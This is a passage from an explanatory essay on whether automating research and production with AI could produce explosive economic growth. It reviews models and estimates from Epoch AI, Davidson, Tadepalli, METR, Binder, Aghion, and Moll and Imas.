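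Returns may also be lower because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra researchers can't shorten that wait. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual models for assuming that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If progress has a maximum speed instead, automation takes research to that speed sooner and growth is constant from then on. Better technology might raise the maximum, for example through faster experiments, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though probably a later one.

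Data could be another limit. Engineers learn much of what they know by watching products in use, and this information accumulates only as fast as the economy makes and uses things. If this information is a gross complement to research effort, even millions of excellent digital researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to generate more of it. AI training already seems to work this way, since more computation helps less when data do not grow with it.

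The last limit is commercial. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until a rival produces a better one. If inventions came ever faster, the period of profit would shrink toward zero, and so would the reason to invest. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion and colleagues in which automating one of two stages of research slows growth, because it shortens the time that the other stage is profitable. This limit seems the least likely of the three to hold, because governments already fund research that firms would not, and an AI developer that uses its own discoveries doesn't need to sell them.

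### Several feedback loops at once

The algebra above treats technology as a single quantity. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into sectors and distinguish two kinds of feedback. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth is explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

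A simple example shows why the combination matters. Suppose the supply of digital research labour depends on the efficiency of software and the efficiency of chips, and that the number of chips is constant. Let r_S and r_H be the returns to research, λ/β, in software and hardware. If digital labour grows at a rate g, software eventually improves at r_S × g and chips at r_H × g. Digital labour then grows at

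(r_S + r_H) × g

and the loop accelerates if r_S + r_H is greater than 1. Two sectors with returns of 0.6 would each slow down alone, but together they would speed up.

Partial automation also adds to the sum. If machines had a weight of 5% in chip research and the returns there were 5, chips would contribute 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Software returns of just over 0.75 would then be enough. This may help explain why, in a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

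The six-year figure comes from a simulation that the paper describes as simple and that starts from fully automated software research, which no laboratory has achieved, so it should not be read as a forecast. The more useful finding is that the other sectors need little automation once software research is fully automated.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, a non-mathematical companion to this work, puts the chance that each loop can sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, in which AI helps to make more chips. These figures are judgements rather than model outputs. The ranking is plausible, but the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because new chips need factories while new software can run on existing computers.

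### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines the software loop alone, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Tadepalli objects that the standard research equation lets quantity replace quality without limit. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

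Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many complementary tasks. AI progress can increase capability, which is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, or efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing power does on the tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks that only people can do still limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, which leaves less computing power for each and adds no labour. Progress can therefore keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

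The test for efficiency compares its growth with the growth of research staff:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff

Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at AI laboratories about 2.4-fold. These are continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives returns of 1.07, just above the required value of 1.

For capability, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly the tasks that only people can do are disappearing. No public record lists them, so the estimate relies on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long a software task takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining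 human-only work. Slightly less than half of the trend comes from better software, and only that part counts here. The formula is

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.61, the returns are 3.45, far above the threshold.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges.

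| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, and progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws is more robust. Researchers also know the least about efficiency. Prices of open AI models imply that it triples each year, while one study of training methods found that improvements independent of model size added only about 9% a year. Progress keeps accelerating in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

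Returns to research may exceed the threshold for accelerating growth only slightly. At returns of 1.07, doubling cumulative research would eventually raise the rate of progress by only 5%. This growth would be hyperbolic in the mathematical sense, but it would hardly feel like an explosion, and a small obstacle could stop it.

The model leaves out an obvious obstacle, the computing power that researchers need for experiments. It also leaves out things that would help, such as improvements in chips, which would add the extra loops in Davidson and colleagues, and the possibility that AI would choose research directions much better than any person. The data also cover different periods, with staff growth measured mostly since late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate from April 2024 to November 2025. The central estimate is so close to 1 that any of these could change the answer.

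### Evidence from inside an AI company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on current acceleration. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

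The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

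METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, an estimate that Lorica (2026) calls tentative in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up. It also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Growth theorists would most like to see the analysis of bottlenecks, but it is among the redactions, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

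Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation plausibly accounts for the difference. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in a securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" it.

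A doubling of the pace is strong evidence that AI now adds a lot to research effort, but it doesn't show whether the returns to research are above or below 1. If AI doubled a laboratory's effective research effort once, with no further increase, and λ = 1, progress would at first be twice as fast whatever the value of β, then slow down as ideas got harder to find. METR would need more than one year of data to distinguish the two cases, because it would have to see whether the pace keeps rising even when growth in staff and computing power isn't speeding up.

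It is even harder to infer growth in the whole economy from progress at one company. Scores on an index of benchmarks don't measure output, and a model that improves twice as fast doesn't make its users' productivity grow twice as fast. In their September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek found no sign of a growth explosion in economic data. Growth was not rising, capital and labour were still gross complements, and computers' share of the capital stock was not rising sharply. They add that this is weak evidence against an approaching acceleration, because a loop that begins inside AI research would give little warning in such statistics. It would show up there only after digital minds had begun doing a large part of the work outside the laboratories.

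## How fast could automated factories reproduce themselves?

In the AK model, growth depends mainly on how much a machine produces each year relative to what it costs to build. The model doesn't specify this ratio, and the price of a single digital worker determines only part of it. A robot needs steel and electronics, a steel mill needs electricity and machinery, and a power station needs steel and concrete. In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate how fast such a network of industries can copy itself.

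### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Von Neumann described an economy as a list of production processes, each of which turns some goods into others. He assumed that doubling a process's inputs doubles its output, that the labour supply can expand without limit, and that all output beyond what workers need to live is reinvested. He proved that such an economy has a highest steady growth rate, now called the von Neumann growth rate, which it can reach only if its industries stay in the right proportions. Mirowski (2001), in *John von Neumann and the Cyborg Incursion into Economics*, quotes the economist Roy Weintraub, who called von Neumann's paper "the single most important article in mathematical economics".

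The growth rate of an economy with two industries can be worked out by hand. Suppose a machine can work either in a steel mill, where it makes 6 tonnes of steel a year, or in a workshop, where it builds one new machine a year from 2 tonnes of steel. Each year 5% of machines wear out. One machine in a mill makes enough steel for three in workshops, so the best split is one to three. Out of 100 machines, 25 make 150 tonnes of steel a year and the other 75 turn it into 75 new machines. Five wear out, so the economy grows by 70% a year. Compounded continuously, that rate doubles the economy in about one year.

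Adding up the machine time needed to build one machine gives the same answer. Each machine takes a year of machine time in the workshop and a third of a year in the mill, or 16 months in total. Growth before wear is therefore 1 divided by 4/3, or 75% a year. If steel mills became twice as productive, growth would rise only to 81%, because most of the machine time goes into assembly.

With hundreds of industries the calculation needs a computer, but the condition is the same for every good:

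output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out capital + g × amount installed as capital

The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g at which all these equations hold at once. In the example, the equation for machines is 75 = 0 + 5 + 0.70 × 100.

### Growth rates from US industry data

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, a funder), makes this calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. The series uses the government's 2017 input-output tables, which list what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how quickly they wear out. Binder assumes that machines do all the work, production methods stay the same as in 2017, and all output goes into further growth.

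How fast automated factories could reproduce themselves depends heavily on how many hours the machines run. Most American plants stand idle for much of the week, so the table compares current operation with three busier schedules. "Full production" means no idle machines during existing shifts. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in wartime, with realistic pauses for maintenance. The last column is a theoretical maximum with no pauses. Each row adds a correction to the row above.

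| Maximum growth per year | Current | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 61% | 77% | 85% | 138% |
| Robots and computers at estimated cost | 56% | 72% | 79% | 126% |
| Costlier mining and fossil fuels | 51% | 64% | 70% | 120% |
| Delays in building and delivery | 45% | 55% | 59% | 95% |
| Doubling time after all corrections | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

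These are continuous rates, so 59% growth raises output by 80% in a year. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns.

For the second row, Binder prices a mass-produced humanoid robot body at $30,000. Working almost round the clock at $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Mental work is cheaper still. Binder uses the same estimate as Erdil and Besiroglu, that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. On that estimate, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers, at about $3,300 per worker.

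If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times the computing power, growth on the emergency schedule would fall from 79% to 46%. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter article for general readers, Binder (2026) writes that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly, but it would lengthen the doubling time from under eleven months to a year and a half. A price of $300,000 per robot is plausible, since the series puts the current price of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Computing costs are even less certain, because estimates of the brain's processing power span four orders of magnitude. Posting on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but expects them to fall quickly.

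A more basic worry is that tables from 2017 may not describe such a different economy. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output today but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. The calculation assumes that machinery would still need the same inputs per dollar of output at that scale. Prices would also change. Binder cites the method's record in its support. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, though growth over those five years was fairly ordinary.

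Data from other rich countries give similar results, so the American result is unlikely to be a quirk of the country's statistics. With free labour and less detailed tables, maximum growth ranges from 39% in Germany to 68% in France, with the United States at 54%. Binder excludes Ireland and Britain because their data are unreliable. All of these countries have mixed economies with many consumer services, though, so their data don't show what would happen if heavy industry dominated.

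The figures are also maximum rates because they assume that all output is reinvested. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If half of output were reinvested, output would double every 20 months. Binder considers that share conservative because rival countries and companies would push each other to invest more. The person who shared Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion to be possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, and the series claims little more than that possibility. It takes full automation as given, and its main use is to show that if machines could do all the work, a shortage of physical capital would not hold growth to a few per cent a year.

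### Ore, oil and electricity

Fast growth would use up the best mineral deposits. Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would require mining roughly that much again. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of copper would then need 1.4 times as much capital as now, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times the current size. But mining is a small part of the economy, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, so more expensive metals would lower maximum growth by only about two percentage points.

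Oil is a much tighter limit. People have already extracted about half of the 3,100 billion barrels that current technology can recover. Doubling the capital stock would take another 700 to 1,000 billion, which is feasible. A fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion, more than the roughly 1,500 billion that remain. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large, and coal could support a far larger one, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

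Growth would be much slower without fossil fuels, because power stations and batteries require so much capital. On the emergency schedule, with equipment prices projected for 2030, an all-electric economy could grow 50% a year on nuclear power or 45% on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, compared with 79% on fossil fuels. Four hours of storage would not run factories through the night, so an economy powered only by solar would grow even more slowly.

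The main table is therefore too optimistic for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels. Its third row, which doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling, lowers emergency growth only to 70%. At 45% growth, the doubling time is already 1.5 years before any construction delays. In the shorter article, Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one. That seems the better headline figure for 2017 methods.

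### When building time becomes the limit

Steel in a half-finished factory produces nothing, and the faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting. Suppose machines could multiply at a rate k if new ones started work at once, but each takes τ years to install. The machines that start work today come from the output of τ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). The growth rate g therefore satisfies

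g = k × e^(−gτ)

Solving this for different machines and delays gives:

| Growth with no delay (k) | With a three-month delay | With a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 57% |
| 200% | 141% | 85% |
| 400% | 227% | 120% |
| 800% | 341% | 161% |

If the delay is as long as the doubling time, growth is exactly half of k, because the economy doubles while each new machine waits to start. Past that point, better machines help less and less. With a one-year delay, machines that reproduce eight times as fast raise growth less than threefold. At k = 400%, shortening the delay from a year to three months raises growth more than doubling k does.

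Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months. The average delay between using materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time, because builders add materials throughout construction. Ignoring equipment delays, an average delay of six months for buildings lowers emergency growth from 79% to 68%, while a delay of one year lowers it to 60% and two years to 49%. Slow construction therefore reduces growth but still leaves it high. It matters far more for any economy that is supposed to double in weeks.

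### Rebuilding the economy first

An economy can grow at its von Neumann rate only if its industries are in the right proportions, and today's are not. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 machines in the two-industry example make steel and machines, in the right proportion, while the other 80 can only make clothes. People still want clothes, so they replace these 80 as they wear out. The first 20 build 15 new machines a year, 5 of which are replacements, so the total stock at first grows 10% a year instead of 70%. All the added machines make steel and machines, so growth speeds up. The stock takes 3.0 years to double the first time, 1.4 years the second and 1.2 years the third.

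The United States would start from a similar position. Construction would have to grow from 4.7% of output to about 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Binder models the change year by year with 71 industries, keeping consumption at its present level, to find the fastest path. The best strategy is to first build up the industries that make capital goods, whatever people eventually want to produce.

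Output of machinery and metals can double within months because the country makes so little of them. Among the industries that matter for growth, electricity and other utilities take the longest to double. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is little spare output to redirect, and new power stations need a lot of capital. On the emergency schedule, with no construction delays, utility output takes 2.4 years to double. An average delay of half a year raises that to about four years. If people also reinvest no more than half of output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

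Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since people are using most of them and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing. The size of the initial investment also matters less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of GDP in automated industry doubles total output in about five years, and investing 0.1% does so in about twelve. All of these periods start once full automation is available. Binder doesn't include the time companies would need to learn how to build automated plants.

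Chip manufacturing could slow this build-out. The forum post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* points out that advanced chips depend on lithography machines that cost about $300 million each and come from a single company, ASML. Chipmakers also have to run real wafers through a plant to find out why some chips fail, and even perfect analysis could not replace these runs. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, expect a shortage of skilled people to limit chip manufacturing through 2034, although they consider a large expansion plausible. Digital workers could relieve that shortage, but they would not shorten the time it takes to process a wafer.

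djbinder replies that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, so it could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Production of AI chips is also already doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. This answers the worry about cost better than the worry about time. An input-output table includes lithography machines in a much broader category of machinery, which hides any single supplier that cannot expand quickly, and Binder acknowledges that a bottleneck could be hidden in this way.

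During the expansion, the main buyers would be other factories, which answers another common objection, that nobody would buy so much output. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that raising living standards would also absorb several doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubles every 20 months would reach ten times its size in five and a half years.

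### A separate estimate of one year

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and giving them advice. Bringing ordinary workers and firms up to the level of the best, and moving office workers into manual jobs, might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second stage, robots do all physical work, including building more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble products and multiply faster than large ones could.

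The tenfold gain is a very rough guess. It multiplies a factor of two for better workers, three for better-run firms and two for more manual workers, assuming that these gains don't overlap and that no factory runs out of equipment. By Binder's figures, running American plants day and night with their existing machines would raise the economy's maximum growth rate by only about 40%, which suggests that a shortage of equipment could greatly limit the first stage.

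For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first uses factory productivity. In 2022 American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of their physical capital, so if all of that value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Night shifts and better management by AI could reduce that to a year or less. The second method starts from a robot that costs $100,000. It works three times as many hours as a person and is twice as productive per hour, so it earns $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. Accounting for the extra factories, and for the need to build them quickly, raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Cheaper mental labour lowers it to about one year.

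Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder is weaker support than it appears, because they credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the first method, and they give the second less weight. Both methods also use today's prices, which come from an economy with a very different mix of industries. Still, dividing value added by capital is a useful check on the 398-industry model because it shows that the one-year figure doesn't depend on the model's details. The number of industrial robots in the world most recently doubled in six years.

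Davidson and Hadshar then assume that technology improves. In many industries, costs fall by a steady proportion each time total production doubles. From such data, they expect the robot population to double between one and five times before robots become cheap enough for the population to grow twice as fast. If this takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula gives an infinite number of robots after six years. The pattern would have to break long before then, because the cost data for chemicals and power plants cover far smaller increases in production than the billionfold increase in robots that they consider.

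### Older and cheaper production methods

Binder's one-year doubling time assumes that robots would work the way people worked in 2017, though they would have little reason to. For example, a mining company pays for workers' lunches, managers' offices and truck cabs, which robots would have little need for. Removing such costs and speeding up construction gives a maximum growth rate of 88% on the emergency schedule.

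Other savings are less certain. The best tenth of plants in a typical industry produce about 50% more than the average from the same inputs, and Binder assumes that AI managers could close about a third of the gap. Factories could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy is a billion times larger by the end of the machine's life and the machine hardly matters. Because robots do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage, many industries would do better with more labour and less equipment. All these changes together give growth of 128% to 141%.

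Automated factories could also save capital by using older production methods. The maximum growth rate of the US economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947, even though the country has become much richer. Most progress in manufacturing replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed per unit of output. With cheap robot labour, a 1947 steel mill that needs fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a modern one that needs five workers and a lot of machinery.

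To test this, Binder uses a computer to choose the best method for each of 97 products from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. For many heavy industrial goods, it selects the oldest methods. Maximum growth is 112% a year if the calculation considers only products that Binder can compare by weight or energy content, such as metals and electricity, and leaves out the costs of human workers. With all 97 products and most of the other savings, it is 169% to 184%. Binder's overall range is 100% to 200% a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

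The lower end of that range is much better supported. It relies mostly on factories that once existed and on removing offices that robots clearly don't need. The upper end relies on comparing products across decades after adjusting for inflation, and on estimates of how flimsy equipment can be. The AI model Claude made those estimates without any measurements to support them. Binder also did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion for the new mix of methods.

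### Energy payback and the fastest possible doubling

Better technology could push growth higher, but any new energy system first has to produce as much energy as it took to build. This takes one energy payback time. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the energy from such panels went into making more of them, their number could grow by at most 10% a day, doubling in about seven days. An economy that runs on these panels cannot keep growing faster than the number of panels.

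With current technology, energy is the slowest industry to reproduce itself. In Binder's model of an economy that runs on today's solar panels, electricity generation has a payback time of 1.6 years, compared with about a month for machine tools. This alone limits growth to 64% a year, and the limit for the whole economy is 48%.

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last 25 years. Binder instead designs a system for one year of use, reasoning that the oldest panels will soon make up only a small share of a fleet that doubles within weeks. The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, with light-absorbing layers half a micrometre thick. Robots unroll it on the ground and staple it down. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry power up to 1,000 kilometres. The complete system has a payback time of 10.4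 days.

The factories that make the panels and cables also take energy to build. In a slowly growing economy this hardly matters, because a factory spreads the cost over decades of output. In a very fast one nearly every factory is new, and the cost falls on the few products it has made so far. Binder's formula for the total payback time in days, where g is growth per day, is

T = 10.4 + 154 × g

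Growth cannot exceed 1/T, so the maximum growth rate g is the positive solution of 154g² + 10.4g = 1. This is 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the system, with waits of up to twelve days at every step of the supply chain, the minimum doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

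Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar range by comparing robots with animals. They take days or weeks as the limit for robots because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence, since nobody knows whether they apply to machines, which need computer chips to reproduce and rats don't. Epoch AI recommends detailed engineering studies instead. Binder's solar design is the only public example it can think of that starts from assumptions about AI workers.

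Binder's design is a long way from a working system. It needs a type of solar cell that no company yet makes on a large scale, and a battery catalyst that laboratories have tested for only hundreds of hours. More importantly, the design covers only the energy supply. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks their production might grow more slowly than energy. So even if the power supply doubled in about a month, the economy could take much longer.

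Growth at the energy limit would also end quickly. Starting from 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now, a solar fleet that doubled every 16 days would cover all of the Earth's land in less than five months. After two or three doublings, it would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, although other designs could avoid caesium and seawater contains more iodine. Further expansion would be limited by how much heat the planet can shed, unless the machines were in space.

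## Why might growth stay slow even with very capable AI?

Factories can copy themselves within a year only if machines do all the work. Many economists who expect very capable AI still doubt that machines will do so soon. Machines may do most jobs long before they can do all of them, and the jobs that still need people could limit how fast the whole economy grows.

### Weak links

Aghion and colleagues put this argument into a model in which output comes from a large number of tasks. People can do every task, and machines can do a share β of them. Each automated task gets an equal part of the machines, K/β, and each of the other tasks gets an equal part of the workforce, L/(1−β). If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output is

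Y = A / (β²/K + (1−β)²/L)

In the same way, someone who covers nine tenths of a route instantly and walks the rest averages only ten times walking pace. An economy can do better, because the people machines replace can move to the remaining tasks. If machines do 90% of tasks, each of the others can have ten times as many workers as before. Output can therefore rise to at most 10 × 10 = 100 times what people would produce without machines.

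In the table, A and L are both 1 and machines do 90% of tasks.

| Machines per worker | Output | Share of income that goes to workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11% |
| 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 93 | 93% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100% |

For any elasticity σ below one, the ceiling on output is (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)), so it depends heavily on both numbers.

| Tasks that machines do | Ceiling, elasticity 0.2 | Ceiling, elasticity 0.5 | Ceiling, elasticity 0.8 |
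|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 18 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 316 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

With an elasticity of one or more, there is no ceiling. Economists don't know the right value. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 but notes that published estimates fall both below and above one.

Most of these ceilings are far above today's output. According to Korinek and colleagues, workers now receive about 60% of US income. With an elasticity of one half and no further automation, the ceiling is current output divided by that share, so even unlimited machines would raise output by only two thirds. If machines also took over 90% of the tasks that people do now, the ceiling would be a hundred times higher, or about 167 times today's output. At 30% growth a year, reaching it would take almost 20 years. Weak links would eventually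 end explosive growth, but they don't rule out a long period of it first.

### Cost disease

In the first table, workers' share of income rises as machines become plentiful. The economist William Baumol described this process, known as the cost disease, in 1967. When an industry improves quickly, its products get cheaper, and if customers don't buy much more of them, the industry's share of the economy shrinks. Spending shifts toward industries that improve slowly, and overall growth slows. Aghion and colleagues give the example of farming, whose share of GDP and employment is falling toward zero.

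Suppose people start out spending half their income on factory goods and half on nursing, with an elasticity of substitution of one half between the two. Factory productivity grows 10% a year, while the number of patients a nurse can care for stays the same. Hospitals have to match factory wages, so nursing becomes more expensive relative to factory goods. Total output grows 5% a year at first, 2.7% after twenty years and 1.2% after forty. By then, factory productivity and the relative price of nursing are both 45 times what they were at the start, nursing takes 87% of all spending, and total output has only tripled.

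A robot that could do the nurses' work would end the slowdown. The cost disease therefore limits growth much more when AI is very good at only some things, such as writing software, than when machines can do nearly everything.

### The pace of automation

Aghion and colleagues show that steady automation can produce steady growth. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output per person eventually grows 2% a year, even if technology improves in no other way. People do an ever smaller share of the tasks but, in the paper's example, still earn about two thirds of all income. This may be why 150 years of automation, from steam engines to computer chips, did not push growth much above 2%.

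Faster growth would require faster automation. For output to grow 30% a year in this model, machines would have to take over about 13% of the remaining tasks every year. If machines eventually took over half of the tasks people do today, output would rise fourfold. Growth would average 4.7% a year if this took thirty years and 15% if it took ten. Both figures assume that firms build machines quickly enough to keep up.

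Automation also has a delayed benefit, because machines keep improving after they take over a task. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate from data on key US industries that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They conclude that the main gain from automation comes from moving work to machines, which improve faster. A newly automated task may therefore add little to growth in its first year and much more over the following decades.

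### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline and think even that would be "massive". A country growing 4.7% a year becomes twice as rich in 15 years, and one growing 16.6% becomes ten times as rich. Moll and Imas are replying to predictions of very fast growth, which are common at AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

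Moll and Imas expect an explosion in AI capabilities, and they show that a textbook Solow model can produce double-digit growth once machines replace workers. But they object that such growth depends on five assumptions, all of which have to hold. AI has to automate work quickly throughout the economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the things it automates. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much economic value. Finally, automated research has to make technology itself grow explosively.

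People who expect faster growth differ from those who expect slow growth mainly on how quickly automation will happen. In the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's main scenarios, growth reaches double digits within the period that Moll and Imas discuss, at 13% by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to that work, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30% by the same year. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50–70%. Such growth might not last. With an elasticity of one half, automating 30% of tasks raises the ceiling on output about twofold. An economy growing 20% a year doubles in less than four years, so it would need to keep automating to sustain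 that rate.

Moll and Imas give several reasons spending might shift away from automated goods. Some jobs are too messy to automate, some services are valuable because a person provides them, and some physical inputs are scarce. Whether this matters depends on how complete automation will be. Suppose 30% of today's work stays human permanently. If the elasticity of substitution between human and machine work is one half, output could still rise about elevenfold, enough for 15 years of growth at 16.6%. With no substitution, output could rise only 3.3-fold, which would limit average growth over those 15 years to about 8%. So these reasons would keep growth slow only if machines can't do a large share of work, there is very little substitution, or automation is slow. Slow automation seems the most likely to keep growth below 10%.

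Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of aligning AI with human goals and the pace of automation, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. But that conclusion applies to AI that can broadly substitute for human labour, and Moll and Imas doubt that AI will do so throughout the economy within 15 years. The two pairs disagree more about when full automation will come than about what it would do. Failing to rule out explosive growth is also a weak result. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the review and Davidson's 2021 report useful thought experiments with limited methods, which seems fair.

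The worry that automation will leave too few buyers is older than today's AI. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that an economy based on mass production must decline once automation removes most jobs, because workers are also the customers. But the income from automated production goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend it or, as in Binder's expansion, buy more machines. Ford's argument is stronger in the short run. If owners neither spent nor invested most of their income, sales would fall and firms would have little reason to expand.

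Cyberattacks would have to cause enormous losses year after year to prevent fast growth. A single disaster lowers output once, but recurring losses lower the growth rate, as extra wear on machines would. If attacks destroyed 5% of all machines every year, growth in the AK economy would fall from 15% a year to 10%. The same losses would stop growth entirely in an economy growing 5% a year.

Moll and Imas are right that double-digit growth needs a lot to go well, but one of their five assumptions, the one about research, looks unnecessary if robots can do physical work. The AK economy and Binder's factories both grow fast even if technology doesn't improve. Explosive technological progress matters more if AI can do only mental work, because people and existing machines would then still have to do all the physical work.

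### A bet on growth through 2033

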